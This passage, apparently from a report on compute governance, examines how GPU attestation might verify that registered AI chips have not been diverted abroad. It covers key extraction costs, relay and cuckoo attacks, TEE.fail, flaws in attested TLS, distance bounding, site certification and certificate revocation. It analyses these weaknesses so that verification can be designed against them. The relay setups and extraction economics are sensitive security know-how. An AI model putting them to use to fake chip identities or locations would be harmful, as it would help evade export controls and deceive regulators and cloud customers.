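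Chip makers have used shared secrets too. The Tegra X2's read-only memory, which is identical in every chip, appears to contain up to 63 keys, one for each manufacturer that wants to send the factory encrypted data to write into fuses. If GPUs shared identity keys as many Android phones do, extracting the key from one GPU could compromise its whole batch, and nobody could use a register of public keys to tell the batch's GPUs apart.

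### One impostor or many

An attacker can use one chip's stolen key to impersonate any number of chips if the verifier doesn't check which chip is responding. For example, a cloud company could advertise 500 H100s and load one stolen identity key into 500 virtual machines that each imitate an H100. Each customer would see a valid NVIDIA certificate and a report with approved measurements. Customers would notice the fraud only if they compared their certificates and found that all of them identified the same GPU. NVIDIA's remote verification service receives the certificates and could look for such duplicates, but NVIDIA hasn't said that it does.

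Under a product check, a thief can also choose which chip to attack. Buhren and Krachenfels note that their second attack scenario works with a key from any processor with AMD's protection, so the thief can extract the key at home and then use it to deceive customers of a distant data centre. The thief would buy the cheapest or weakest model that the verifier accepts. If a verifier accepts four generations of GPU, the thief needs to break only the easiest of the four.

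After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to accept only processors that they knew to be in physically secure places. They check whether a processor is on a register of known machines, rather than just whether it is a genuine product, so a key stolen from an unlisted processor no longer helps an attacker. This works because the projects trust the people who guard the listed machines. A regulator can't rely on that trust when those people are the ones it is checking.

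If GPUs are checked against a register of public keys, an owner who wants to hide that 50 are missing has to extract the key from each one before shipping it. If each GPU took as much preparation and work as the attack on AMD's Zen 3 processor, one person would need about 240 hours, or six working weeks. A company could manage that, but it would need access to every GPU and would risk breaking one with each extraction.

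### What an extraction costs compared with a GPU

If an H100 is worth $25,000, the $42 of equipment for the AMD attack is less than 0.2% of the price of one GPU, and the $1,000 for TEE.fail is 4%. The older figure of $170,000 is the price of about seven GPUs, and comes to $3,400 per GPU if spread over 50 diverted GPUs. Cheaper equipment matters most for hobbyists and small firms, since a company with thousands of GPUs could have paid the old price.

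The main expense is likely to be the specialists who have to find a method that works. Let *F* be the cost of developing the attack, *v* the cost of applying it to one more GPU, *q* the chance of ruining that GPU, *P* its price, and *g* what the owner gains by diverting it. For *n* GPUs, the profit is

*n*(*g* − *v* − *qP*) − *F*

Suppose five specialists at $200,000 a year need two years, so *F* is $2 million. Each extraction then takes $1,000 of labour and ruins one GPU in ten, an average loss of $2,500 per GPU. If a buyer abroad pays $10,000 above the normal price, the owner makes 10,000 − 1,000 − 2,500 = $6,500 per GPU before subtracting *F*, and needs to divert at least 308 GPUs to break even. The scheme loses almost $1.7 million with 50 GPUs and earns $4.5 million with 1,000.

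All these inputs are guesses, but the formula shows that a high development cost is fragile protection, because only one group has to pay it. If researchers publish a method, or a criminal group sells a kit for $50,000, the break-even point drops from 308 GPUs to eight. A high cost per chip protects for longer. If each extraction had a 40% chance of ruining the GPU, the expected loss of $10,000 would cancel the whole gain, however many GPUs the owner had and however cheap the kit was.

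The comparison is worse for a verifier who accepts any genuine H100. A fraudulent cloud company needs only one key, which it can use to deceive every customer, so it can afford to ruin several GPUs extracting it. Price is also a poor guide to what a state would do, since a state may want the computing power at almost any cost.

An owner who only has to beat the register check would probably first try leaving the key in the diverted GPU and forwarding the auditor's challenges there, which is cheaper than extracting the key.

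## Relay: a genuine chip answering for a different machine

An owner who has shipped a registered H100 abroad can leave a small computer in its slot that forwards the auditor's nonce to the GPU and returns the signed report. The report passes even a register check, without anyone copying a key or forging a certificate.

A verifier can't tell from the nonce or the signature how far a report has travelled, because the report contains the same bits after two metres of cable as after 9,000 kilometres. Longer keys wouldn't help, because a relay works without breaking them.

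### From chess to the cuckoo attack

The mathematician John Conway described the trick in 1976 with a story about a girl who plays two chess grandmasters at once. She plays black on one board and white on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so she either draws both games or wins one, even if she barely knows the rules.

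In 1987, Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio pointed out that cryptographic identity checks are vulnerable to relaying. In Desmedt's example, a customer pays for a meal at a restaurant run by criminals. The restaurant's terminal secretly passes messages between the customer's card and an accomplice who is buying diamonds. The jeweller's terminal sends a challenge, the customer's card answers it, and the customer pays for the diamonds. Desmedt called this "mafia fraud".

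Copying moves takes time, so a strict clock could expose the girl. Thomas Beth and Desmedt proposed such a defence in 1990, and in 1993 Stefan Brands and David Chaum turned it into a practical method called distance bounding. The device first commits to a string of secret random bits, so it can't change them later. The verifier sends one random bit and starts a clock. The device immediately returns the XOR of that bit and its next secret bit. After many rounds, the device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

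The device computes only the XOR while the verifier is timing it, and a simple circuit can do that in nanoseconds. The slow signature comes afterwards. A relay near the verifier has to either wait for the distant device and answer late, or guess and be right half the time in each round. Over 20 rounds, guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts.

Bryan Parno applied the idea to trusted platform modules (TPMs) in 2008. A user who wants to know whether their computer is free of malware asks its TPM for a signed report. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a TPM in a clean machine that the attacker owns, so the user receives a genuine report about the wrong computer. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

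As one remedy, Parno considered printing a code derived from the TPM's public key on the computer's case, so that the user could check that the right TPM had answered. This works because malware can't physically move the TPM, but the owner of an H100 can move the GPU. A register of public keys serves the same purpose as the printed code. It can expose an unregistered GPU answering in place of a missing one, but it can't show that a registered GPU is answering from abroad, because the GPU's key still matches its entry.

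### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues used a cuckoo attack against NVIDIA's scheme in their 2025 paper, TEE.fail. They had already extracted an Intel server's key, so they could sign false reports about the processor, but they had no GPU key. They therefore took an attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as if it came from their own machine.

They tried this on two applications that relied on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any hardware protection, so the operator could have read everything users entered.

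The GPU's signature was valid and its report was accurate. But NVIDIA's reports are not bound to the virtual machine that the GPU is working for, as the journalist Dan Goodin (2025) wrote in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The verifier received one report about a processor and another about a GPU, and nothing in the GPU's report showed that the two were connected.

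An honest virtual machine normally supplies that connection. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, a 2025 report by the security company CENSUS, describes a typical arrangement with an H100 on Google's cloud:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the confidential virtual machine.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate. The processor signs a report that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
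3. The client checks this report, then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
4. The server generates a second nonce, obtains the GPU's report, and has NVIDIA's service check it.
5. The client receives the result and sends its work over the same connection.

The client never communicates with the GPU directly and doesn't choose the GPU's nonce. It relies on the server program to request attestation from the GPU that will do the work. This is reasonable if the processor's report is genuine, because the client then knows which program is running. The TEE.fail team could forge that report, so they could run a program that requested attestation from any GPU they chose.

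Putting the processor's serial number into the GPU's nonce wouldn't have stopped the team, since a GPU signs whatever nonce it receives. Even a GPU report that identified the encrypted session between the GPU and its driver would not have been enough, because the team could have copied the session's identifier from the other computer into its forged processor report. The client needs a connection to the GPU that doesn't depend on trusting the processor.

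### Ending the session inside the chip

Such a connection would be an encrypted session between the client and the GPU itself, and the GPU would include the session's secret in what it signs. Diffie–Hellman key exchange is the usual way to agree on a secret over an open line, and a toy version shows how signing the secret exposes an impostor.

Each party picks a private number, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after division by 23. It then raises the number it receives to its own private power and again takes the remainder. Both parties arrive at the same secret. Suppose an impostor sits between the client and a genuine chip and runs a separate session with each:

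| Session | Private numbers | Numbers sent | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and impostor | 6 and 15 | 8 and 19 | 2 |
| Impostor and genuine chip | 15 and 13 | 19 and 21 | 7 |

If the chip signs only a nonce, the impostor can forward its report and the client will accept it. If the chip also signs a hash of its session secret, the report contains the hash of 7, while the client expects the hash of 2. The impostor can't change the hash without breaking the signature. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves.)

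The client must then send its work through this session. Otherwise, the genuine chip could pass the check while an unprotected machine received the data over another connection. When both conditions hold, the same chip signs the report and decrypts the work.

The H100 doesn't offer a remote client a session that ends at the GPU. Its SPDM session runs between the GPU and the driver in the virtual machine, so the client's own session ends at the processor. Binding an attestation report to a session has also proved difficult on processors, where engineers have been trying to do it for years.

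### The flaw in attested TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so that a client can check the server's software before sending secrets. Some versions send the report in place of the server's usual certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that an attacker could divert clients using these versions to a different server. The client can tell that it has reached a genuine machine with the right software, but not whose machine it is.

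A second analysis, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), found that relay attacks remain possible even after engineers fix this problem. It examined designs that produce the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches a simplified model of a protocol for message sequences that would break a stated security property.

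A ProVerif analysis covered seven ways of tying the report to the connection. Four put a single value into the report: a nonce from the TLS handshake, a separate nonce for attestation, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values. The analysis found that all seven let an attacker make the client accept a report from a different machine.

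If the client relies on a nonce alone, the attacker can forward it to a genuine machine, as in the toy example. A report that contains the server's public key is harder to misuse, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. An attacker who has that key can present a genuine report containing the right public key, complete the handshake with the client, and read everything that follows. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the public entry for the flaw in Cocos AI, describes this kind of attack, in which the attacker extracts the temporary TLS key.

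That condition rules out many attackers, but the key is less well protected than the chip's own attestation key. Software inside the virtual machine usually generates the key, and a bug or a poor source of random numbers could expose it. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return values that were not random enough and still report success.

The victim may not notice the attack. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a general form in which the adversary reads a client's secret request and uses the genuine service to carry out the computation, so the client still gets the result it expects.

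The flaw is hard to fix because TLS creates the key that encrypts the client's data only at the end of the handshake, so a report signed earlier can't contain a hash of that key. Sardar and colleagues think it may be impossible to bind a report to the data key through attestation during the handshake alone, and they advise developers to produce the report afterwards. Sardar's April 2026 slides, *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, list no known attacks on that approach, which is encouraging but weaker than a proof that none exist.

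The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers told the first affected developer in October 2025, and Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem in February 2026. By September 2026, Privasys had switched to performing attestation after the handshake, and an industry group had archived its vulnerable software. In the researchers' analysis, implementations by Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable. An outside security firm had reviewed Meta's design at length without finding the relay attack.

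These failures concern impostors who want to read a client's data. Even perfect session binding wouldn't reveal that a GPU has been diverted. The computer in the empty slot doesn't need to run two sessions, because it can forward the auditor's encrypted messages to the GPU abroad without decrypting them. The auditor then has one secure session with the registered GPU, which does whatever work the auditor sends. Session binding therefore protects the hospital that rents an H100, but it doesn't show a regulator where an owner keeps one.

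An auditor can make some frauds harder by giving every GPU a demanding task at the same moment, because the owner then can't use one spare GPU to do the work of 50. The 50 diverted GPUs can still do their own share from abroad, but the owner has to interrupt whatever else they were running.

### Timing the answer

A long cable adds delay, and the owner can't remove it. If a verifier sends a challenge and waits for the answer, the distance to whatever computed the answer satisfies

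*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

Here *d* is the distance, *v* is the highest speed the signal could have travelled at, *t* is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the answer, and *p* is the shortest time the device could have taken to process the challenge. Dividing by two accounts for the round trip.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the verifier measures a response time of 21 milliseconds and believes that the GPU needs 20 milliseconds to sign. One millisecond remains for the round trip, so the GPU appears to be at most 100 kilometres away. But if the GPU can sign in 10 milliseconds, 11 milliseconds remain and it could be 1,100 kilometres away.

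An owner who used radio links for most of the route could send signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The same uncertainty would then hide 1,500 kilometres. A cautious verifier would assume that speed and set *p* to zero, but the 21-millisecond answer would then give a bound of 3,150 kilometres.

Attestation hardware is often much slower than this. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a separate TPM chip and 300 milliseconds from a TPM simulated in software. A 5% variation in the separate chip's time would be enough to hide a relay to a machine 2,750 kilometres away by fibre. An H100 must also sign after it receives the nonce, so the signing time falls within the measured interval. Brands and Chaum's fast exchange of single bits avoids this, but a GPU would need circuits or firmware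 designed for it.

The network adds uncertainty too, though only in one direction. Congestion and roundabout routes make an answer later, never earlier, so the verifier can repeat the challenge and use the fastest answer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* gives some idea of the precision this allows. Its researchers timed connections to rented servers from measuring points whose positions were publicly listed:

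| Rented server | Measuring points used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Said to be in Sofia | 30 | Tightest limit was 3,168 km; couldn't rule out Reykjavik |
| Server with a V100 GPU | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site |
| Server with a B200 GPU | 168 | Within 44 km of the declared site |

The B200's server answered the nearest measuring point in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts it within 79 kilometres of that point. A regulator that wanted to catch exports to another continent could accept much less precision. But it would need measuring points near every data centre it wanted to check.

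The researchers also discarded a physically impossible time from one other measuring point, whose listed position was probably wrong. As far as anyone knows, this error was innocent, but an owner trying to deceive a regulator could create one like it by adding a measuring point to a public network and listing it in the wrong country. The regulator should therefore use its own servers, or ones whose positions it has checked.

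These tests timed the server's network connection, and the GPU took no part in the reply. An owner could leave the server in place to answer the timing messages and keep the GPU abroad. To locate the GPU, the regulator has to time an answer that requires the GPU's secret key.

If it does so, distance bounding works fairly well even when the owner runs the site. The owner can alter all the software and cabling, but can't make a distant GPU's answer arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the key is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because the owner's network may be congested or the owner may have deliberately delayed the reply. The regulator could treat every slow answer as a failure and send an inspector, but this would work only if honest sites rarely failed.

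Even a tight bound only narrows the location to an area, so a GPU 60 kilometres away in an unregistered warehouse, or one just across a border, may pass. An extracted key kept beside the regulator's server would also pass.

### Certifying the site

A data-centre operator knows which machines it has and can sign a statement identifying them. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" as a general name for evidence that a confidential workload is running on hardware in a known provider's facility. They compare two ways of producing such evidence.

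Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are the simpler scheme. When the operator installs a server, the processor generates an identifier that lasts until the next factory reset, and the operator signs a certificate for it. Later, a customer compares the identifier in the processor's attestation evidence with the one in the operator's certificate. If they match, the processor is in that operator's inventory.

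The other method, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds the operator-certified TPM described in the earlier *Proof of Cloud* paper. It compares overlapping measurements from the TPM and the confidential virtual machine to check that they come from the same computer. It also limits response time, which should reveal a long relay, and can detect tampering with the software that manages the virtual machines. This method covers more attacks but takes more work to install.

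Sakurai extends the simple method to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm by having the operator sign a certificate for each chip's permanent identifier. An attacker with an Intel server at home can't use a cloud company's certificate, because the attacker's report contains a different identifier. Checking the certificate added about 5 milliseconds to the attestation of Intel processors. The Arm test used an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

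The attacker could still forward the challenge to one of the cloud company's own machines and return that machine's report, in which the identifier would match. Sakurai relies on session binding to stop this and assumes that nobody can extract the session's private key without physical access. Site certification and session binding are both needed because the certificate identifies the building, and the session shows that the client's data is going to the machine named in the report.

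*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Microsoft's attestation includes a certificate showing that a machine is in its cloud. But Google's reports for virtual machines on Intel processors had no equivalent signature when the engineer wrote the essay. Anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it on their own Intel server, and get a report that looked as if it came from a Google data centre.

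An operator's certificate describes the inventory on the day the operator signed it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could move a certified machine out of the building, and it would still pass until the certificate expired or the operator withdrew it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the certified organisation's machines.

A regulator's main suspect is the owner of the diverted GPUs, who runs the data centre and would be signing statements about itself, so somebody else has to do the certifying. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, comes closer to what a regulator needs. According to Sakurai, its procedures can include having members witness the machine in person or attaching radio tags that show tampering, and a majority of members must approve each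 new entry. Sakurai considers this costly compared with letting each organisation sign for itself, but it makes the certification independent of the owner.

An outside witness still sees the machine only once. The owner could move it the next day, so the register would need repeated visits, tags that report removal, or a response-time test between visits.

### Recognising the GPU by its timing

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* also tries to recognise the GPU itself. A GPU contains many small processing units, spread across the die, and each takes a slightly different time to reach a given part of the memory. The program measures each unit's times and produces a map.

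The map barely changed while an RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours. Each of the 358 maps recorded in that time had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. The researchers also compared this GPU with an RTX PRO 6000. They removed differences in average speed and asked a simple classifier to assign each processing unit's measurements to one of the two GPUs. It was right for all 358 units.

That 100% accuracy comes from two dies of different models, with different numbers of processing units and cache sizes. The study used five rented GPUs in all, each a different model. It cites earlier work for the claim that GPUs of the same model can be told apart, but doesn't test it. An auditor would have to tell one H100 from another. Among 1,000 H100s there are 499,500 pairs, so a method that confused one pair in 100,000 would still produce about five mix-ups.

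The fingerprint described in the study doesn't prevent relay, because the GPU that produces the map doesn't also have to answer the timing messages. The server's network connection answers those messages, and a separate program produces the map. The owner could leave a computer at the declared site to answer the messages and run the program on the diverted GPU. That GPU would produce the correct map, since it counts its own clock cycles, which aren't affected by its distance from the auditor. The study argues that relay would fail because a different GPU placed near the measuring point would produce the wrong map, but this would be true if the same GPU had to do both tasks.

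The auditor can't easily detect a relay by timing the map itself. A sweep of the whole B200 took about 2.5 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time would hide the delay from relaying to a chip 2,500 kilometres away.

An owner with full control of the server might not need the GPU at all, because nothing in the GPU signs the measurements and altered software could make up numbers that fit the recorded map. The random seeds in Tee and Happel's scheme make this harder, but the owner might build a model that predicts the GPU's responses. The topology study describes its method as not tamper-proof and explains what it can check when the host cooperates. A cloud customer could use the method to notice that a provider had quietly swapped one GPU model for another, but the results are weak evidence if the owner has prepared for the test.

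An inspector inside the building can also unplug the server from every network and send the challenge from a laptop. A GPU abroad then can't answer unless the owner has hidden another connection, such as a radio link in the server's case. The inspector can search for one or move the server into a room that blocks radio signals. If a registered H100 still signs a fresh nonce there, its key is in the room.

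## Revoking a compromised identity and issuing a new one

Nobody can disable a copied key, so a thief who has extracted a GPU's device identity key can keep producing valid signatures with it. The maker can revoke the matching certificate, but that protects only the verifiers that receive the revocation information.

### Revocation lists and status queries

A certificate authority can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed and dated list of the certificates it has revoked. Intel uses this method for its server processors. In its specification (Intel, 2020), the root authority publishes one list, and two intermediate authorities publish one each, the first for single-processor machines and the second for multiprocessor machines. An outdated list still has a valid signature, so a careful verifier checks whether the list's next update is overdue. It can also refuse any list with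 a lower number than one it has already received.

For the TEE.fail attack, researchers built a bot that signed fake reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key and asked verifiers to make sure that their copies of Intel's revocation lists dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older list, so it kept accepting the fake reports.

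NVIDIA uses online status queries (OCSP) instead of revocation lists for its GPUs. In NVIDIA's published example, the query identifies the certificate by its serial number and two hashes that describe its issuer. The server signs its answer with a key that has its own certificate, valid for three years. That certificate is marked as exempt from revocation checks, because verifiers would otherwise need a second server to check the first one's certificate. As a result, someone who stole the server's key could sign "good" answers about that issuer's certificates until the server's certificate expired.

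NVIDIA's current tools also report why a certificate was revoked and warn if it is only on hold. Under the general certificate standard, a hold is the only kind of revocation the issuer can undo. NVIDIA could therefore suspend a GPU's identity while investigating a suspected theft.

### When the verifier has no fresh answer

A verifier that skips the revocation query will accept a revoked certificate indefinitely. If it sends the query but accepts the GPU when no answer arrives, an attacker who controls the network can defeat revocation by blocking the query. If it rejects the GPU instead, an outage at NVIDIA could lock customers out of genuine GPUs.

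According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, NVIDIA's remote verification service returns an error and an empty result if it can't reach the status server, or if the status is "revoked" or "unknown".

Intel's Trust Authority can check a GPU's evidence with a local program, but the program still gets certificate statuses from NVIDIA. At a site without an internet connection, its requests for them time out unless the customer has a local store of statuses, such as the one in NVIDIA's on-premises product. If the customer refreshed that store once a week, a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA revoked just after a refresh could pass verification for almost seven more days.

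Checking for revocation is easier for a regulator, because it doesn't need to decide on the spot whether to trust a device. An inspector in a building without a network connection can send the device a nonce, save the signed report, and query the certificate's status back at the office.

### Noticing that a key has been copied

Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers had announced their attack. A thief who keeps the theft secret leaves much less evidence, because signatures made with the copied key look the same as those made with the original.

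If the same device identity appears in two distant places at nearly the same time, its key may have been copied. For example, if a verification service receives a report from Oslo at 10:00 and another from Singapore at 10:04, both signed with one GPU's key, the GPU can't have travelled between them. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that could detect a similar conflict. When a provider's confidential virtual machine first passes attestation, the network permanently ties it to the provider's internet address, and the machine must attest again about every 72 minutes. But an address is weak evidence of location, because a thief may be able to send traffic through the original device's network.

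A counter gives better evidence that a key has been copied. Suppose each report includes a number that goes up by one every time the chip signs, and a thief copies the key when the counter is at 412. The genuine GPU signs reports 413 and 414. If the copy then signs a report 413, the verifier receives the same number twice. The thief could choose 1,000 instead, since the key can sign any number, but then the genuine GPU's report 415 would arrive out of order. Either pattern shows that two devices have the key, but not which one is genuine. NVIDIA doesn't appear to document such a counter for the H100.

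An unexpected change in a GPU's attestation key could also reveal that someone has stolen its device identity key. The attestation key should stay the same until the firmware changes, provided that nothing random is used to derive it. A thief who has only the device identity key must certify a different attestation key, so a verifier that had saved the old one would detect a change without a firmware update.

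These methods all need an observer who sees both devices. The devices themselves may be unable to help. Intel's SGX has a related problem. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that run several copies of a protected program on one machine, which are possible because a program can't tell whether other copies of it are running there.

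An owner who diverts a GPU can avoid conflicting reports by copying its key and counter, shipping the GPU abroad, and never using it for attestation again. The copy continues with report 413 from the usual address in Oslo, so the auditor sees one device with an unbroken history. If the owner has also copied the secret behind the attestation key, that key stays the same too. Timing fingerprints like those in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* don't depend on the maker's keys, but the owner could falsify them.

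The auditor would then have to look for the GPU itself, for example by opening the server. Customs officers who seized a smuggled H100 could also expose the fraud by sending it a nonce and looking up its public key in the register. If the register placed that GPU in Oslo, and something in Oslo was still answering challenges as that GPU with no connection to the seized one, someone must have copied the key.

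### Replacing what was lost

A stolen attestation key is the easiest to replace, because a firmware update gives the chip a new one. Verifiers can then reject the old firmware version. NVIDIA can also force everyone to reject that version by revoking the certificate for its reference measurements. In its troubleshooting guide, NVIDIA tells users to switch to a version that is still valid if this happens.

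Updating the chip doesn't by itself revoke a compromised identity. The Open Compute Project's draft on device identity distinguishes revoking a certificate from "deactivating" it, which happens when a change in firmware or settings gives the chip a different key. If the owner reverses the change, the chip gets its old key back and the certificate works again.

A firmware update can't change a secret in fuses, so if the device identity key leaks, the maker has to revoke its certificate, and the GPU permanently loses its identity. When a GPU's certificate is revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The GPU can still compute as well as before, so a regulator shouldn't simply delete it from the register. Otherwise an owner could deliberately leak a key, have the GPU removed from the register, and export it. The regulator could instead keep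 the GPU on a separate list and require the owner to hand it in or show it to inspectors.

### One hundred thousand chips and fifty false certificates

The choice is harder if the problem lies with a facility's issuing certificate. Suppose a facility has certified 100,000 genuine GPUs, and a thief has used its signing key to make 50 false certificates. The maker has several possible responses:

| Response | False certificates still accepted | Genuine GPUs rejected |
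|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Revoke the false certificates that the maker has found | Those it hasn't found | Normally 0 |
| Revoke the facility's issuing certificate | 0 | 100,000 |
| Accept only GPUs on a list of known good keys | 0 | 0, if the list is complete |

Revoking the issuing certificate would reject 100,000 genuine GPUs, or 2,000 for every forgery. At $25,000 each, GPUs worth $2.5 billion could no longer prove their identity. Revocation makes sense only if accepting one forgery does more harm than rejecting 2,000 genuine GPUs. The manufacturer can reduce the damage in advance by using more issuing authorities. If 20 authorities each certified 5,000 GPUs, revoking one would reject only those 5,000.

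Revoking only the false certificates is difficult because the thief signed them on a private computer, so the maker has no record of them. A status server might catch a forgery with an invented serial number by returning "unknown", so a clever thief would reuse a genuine GPU's serial number. NVIDIA's example query contains neither the GPU's public key nor a hash of the whole certificate, so the server couldn't distinguish the forgery from the genuine certificate and would return "good" for both. If the maker revoked that serial number, it would also reject the genuine GPU.

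A list of known good public keys avoids this, because the thief's keys aren't on it. The list would need only a 48-byte hash of each key, or 4.8 megabytes in total. The maker could also use it to issue new certificates. The thief never had the GPUs' private keys, so a new authority could certify the same public keys before the maker revoked the old authority. Verifiers would need to get the new certificates from a server, since the GPUs would still supply the old ones.

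The list has to come from records that the attacker couldn't change. If the facility's own signing service issued the 50 false certificates, the maker's database may include their keys alongside the genuine ones. Suppose a comparison with production records clears 99,800 GPUs and leaves 250 entries in doubt, 50 of them false. The maker could suspend all 250 and ask the owners of the 200 genuine GPUs to present them for inspection. This would inconvenience the owners of 200 GPUs instead of seriously disrupting all 100,000.

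### Intel's recovery process

Intel designed SGX so that keys could be replaced. Anati (2016) explains in *TEE*, a set of Intel slides, that each security-critical component has a version number that goes up with a security fix. As on AMD's processors, the provisioning keys come from a root key and the firmware's version, and old firmware can't compute newer keys.

A new key needs a new certificate. For machines with several processors, Intel's registration service can store the machine's root keys and derive later public keys from them. Intel can then issue certificates for future versions without collecting a new public key from the machine. This requires a database of device secrets that an intruder could copy.

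Intel calls a round of updates a Trusted Computing Base Recovery. It works roughly as follows:

1. Intel discloses the flaw, and publishes new certificates and new reference data for judging which machines are up to date.
2. Operators install the fix. Some fixes load while the machine is running, but others need a new BIOS (the motherboard's start-up firmware) and a full restart.
3. Operators fetch the new certificates and refresh any stored copies of the reference data.
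4. Verifiers switch to the new data and see unpatched machines as out of date.

To check whether a machine is up to date, verifiers can request "early" data, which Intel publishes at disclosure, or "standard" data, which follows 12 months later and is the default. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists these dates for round 21 as 10 February 2026 and 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier that uses the default therefore still has data from before that round, and may rate a machine without the round's fixes as up to date.

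Intel says immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of users, whose machines haven't had the update. Verifiers that want an intermediate option can request the data for a particular round, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. Recovery also depends on Intel continuing to support the processor. When a product's servicing period ends, Intel stops providing updates to the broad market but may offer them for a fee.

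This process works well when an update fixes the flaw that leaked the key, but microcode can't repair the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits. An attacker who still has access to the machine could extract the new key too, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. Second-hand processors are also a concern because a previous owner may have extracted the key months before the sale. In the Intel forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked whether re-provisioning a processor and then locking it away would restore trust, but the thread shows no reply.

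If the root key itself leaks, new versions don't help, because the thief can derive the key for each one. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* discusses a researcher's claim to have extracted such keys because flawed microcode failed to clear them. Mithril thought the practical damage was small, partly because the affected processors were no longer supported.

### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted

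In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long fixes took to reach users. At the time, many machines could regain trusted status only through a BIOS update from the computer or motherboard maker. The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six of these makers and searched them for the microcode that fixed six well-known SGX flaws.

The typical company took 52 days after a flaw became public to release fixes for half of its affected products. HP was the fastest at 25 days, and Lenovo the slowest at 125. These figures understate the delay, because they leave out products that never got a fix and the time owners took to install one.

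Intel's own schedule could be even slower. Intel disclosed a group of flaws on 9 August 2022, but two months later its attestation service still gave affected machines the status "TRUSTED". It had planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after disclosure. After the researchers told Intel what they could do in the meantime, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023.

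The researchers had used the delay to break into Secret Network, three years before the TEE.fail team did so by a different method. They bought a server with a vulnerable processor, joined the network as an ordinary participant, and extracted the shared master key. The network's operators then blocked new registrations, excluded vulnerable types of machine, and switched to a new master key. But anyone with the old key could still decrypt the transactions already on the blockchain.

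PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, had the opposite problem. It accepted machines even though Intel's service reported them as out of date, presumably because its maker didn't want to lose customers. The researchers extracted disc decryption keys from it. Both cases suggest that a regulator should decide before any theft how many days owners have to install an update, and what happens to GPUs that aren't updated in time.

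SGX's older attestation scheme also made it hard to single out a compromised machine. Processors signed as anonymous members of a group, so that nobody could track an individual computer. Secret Network therefore had to exclude whole groups of machines with the same processor type and microcode version. A GPU's certificate identifies one chip, which gives up that privacy but lets the maker revoke one identity at a time.

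### Certificates from another authority

So far, the maker has decided which identities to revoke. A state that distrusts the maker may fear that it will refuse to revoke a stolen identity, or revoke uncompromised ones for political reasons. The Open Compute Project's draft, whose contributors include engineers from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, would allow several authorities to certify the same device. Each verifier could then ask for the certificate chain it trusts.

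To get a certificate, the device signs a message containing its request and the authority's nonce, using an attestation key that already has a trusted certificate chain. The signature shows that the request came from a particular device. The chain is usually the maker's, so the new authority still depends on the maker at this point.

If two rival states each certified the GPUs covered by a treaty and accepted only their own certificates, either state could revoke a GPU's certificate without asking the maker or the other state. It would have to build its own revocation system, because the draft leaves revocation out. Several other parts of the draft, including the section on confidential computing, are still marked "TODO".

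An authority can also choose which of the device's keys to certify. A company that rents a device could certify a key that depends on the owner's settings and the first changeable firmware. If the owner altered either, the device would have a different key and the company's certificate would no longer match it.

If the maker secretly kept a copy of the key, both states would be certifying an identity the maker could imitate. With a design like Caliptra, each state could contribute half of the random bits that go into the local identity key, so a copy of the factory secret would no longer be enough to imitate the device. But the states would still have to inspect or trust the circuits and read-only code that handle those bits, because the maker designed them.

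### When the algorithm grows old

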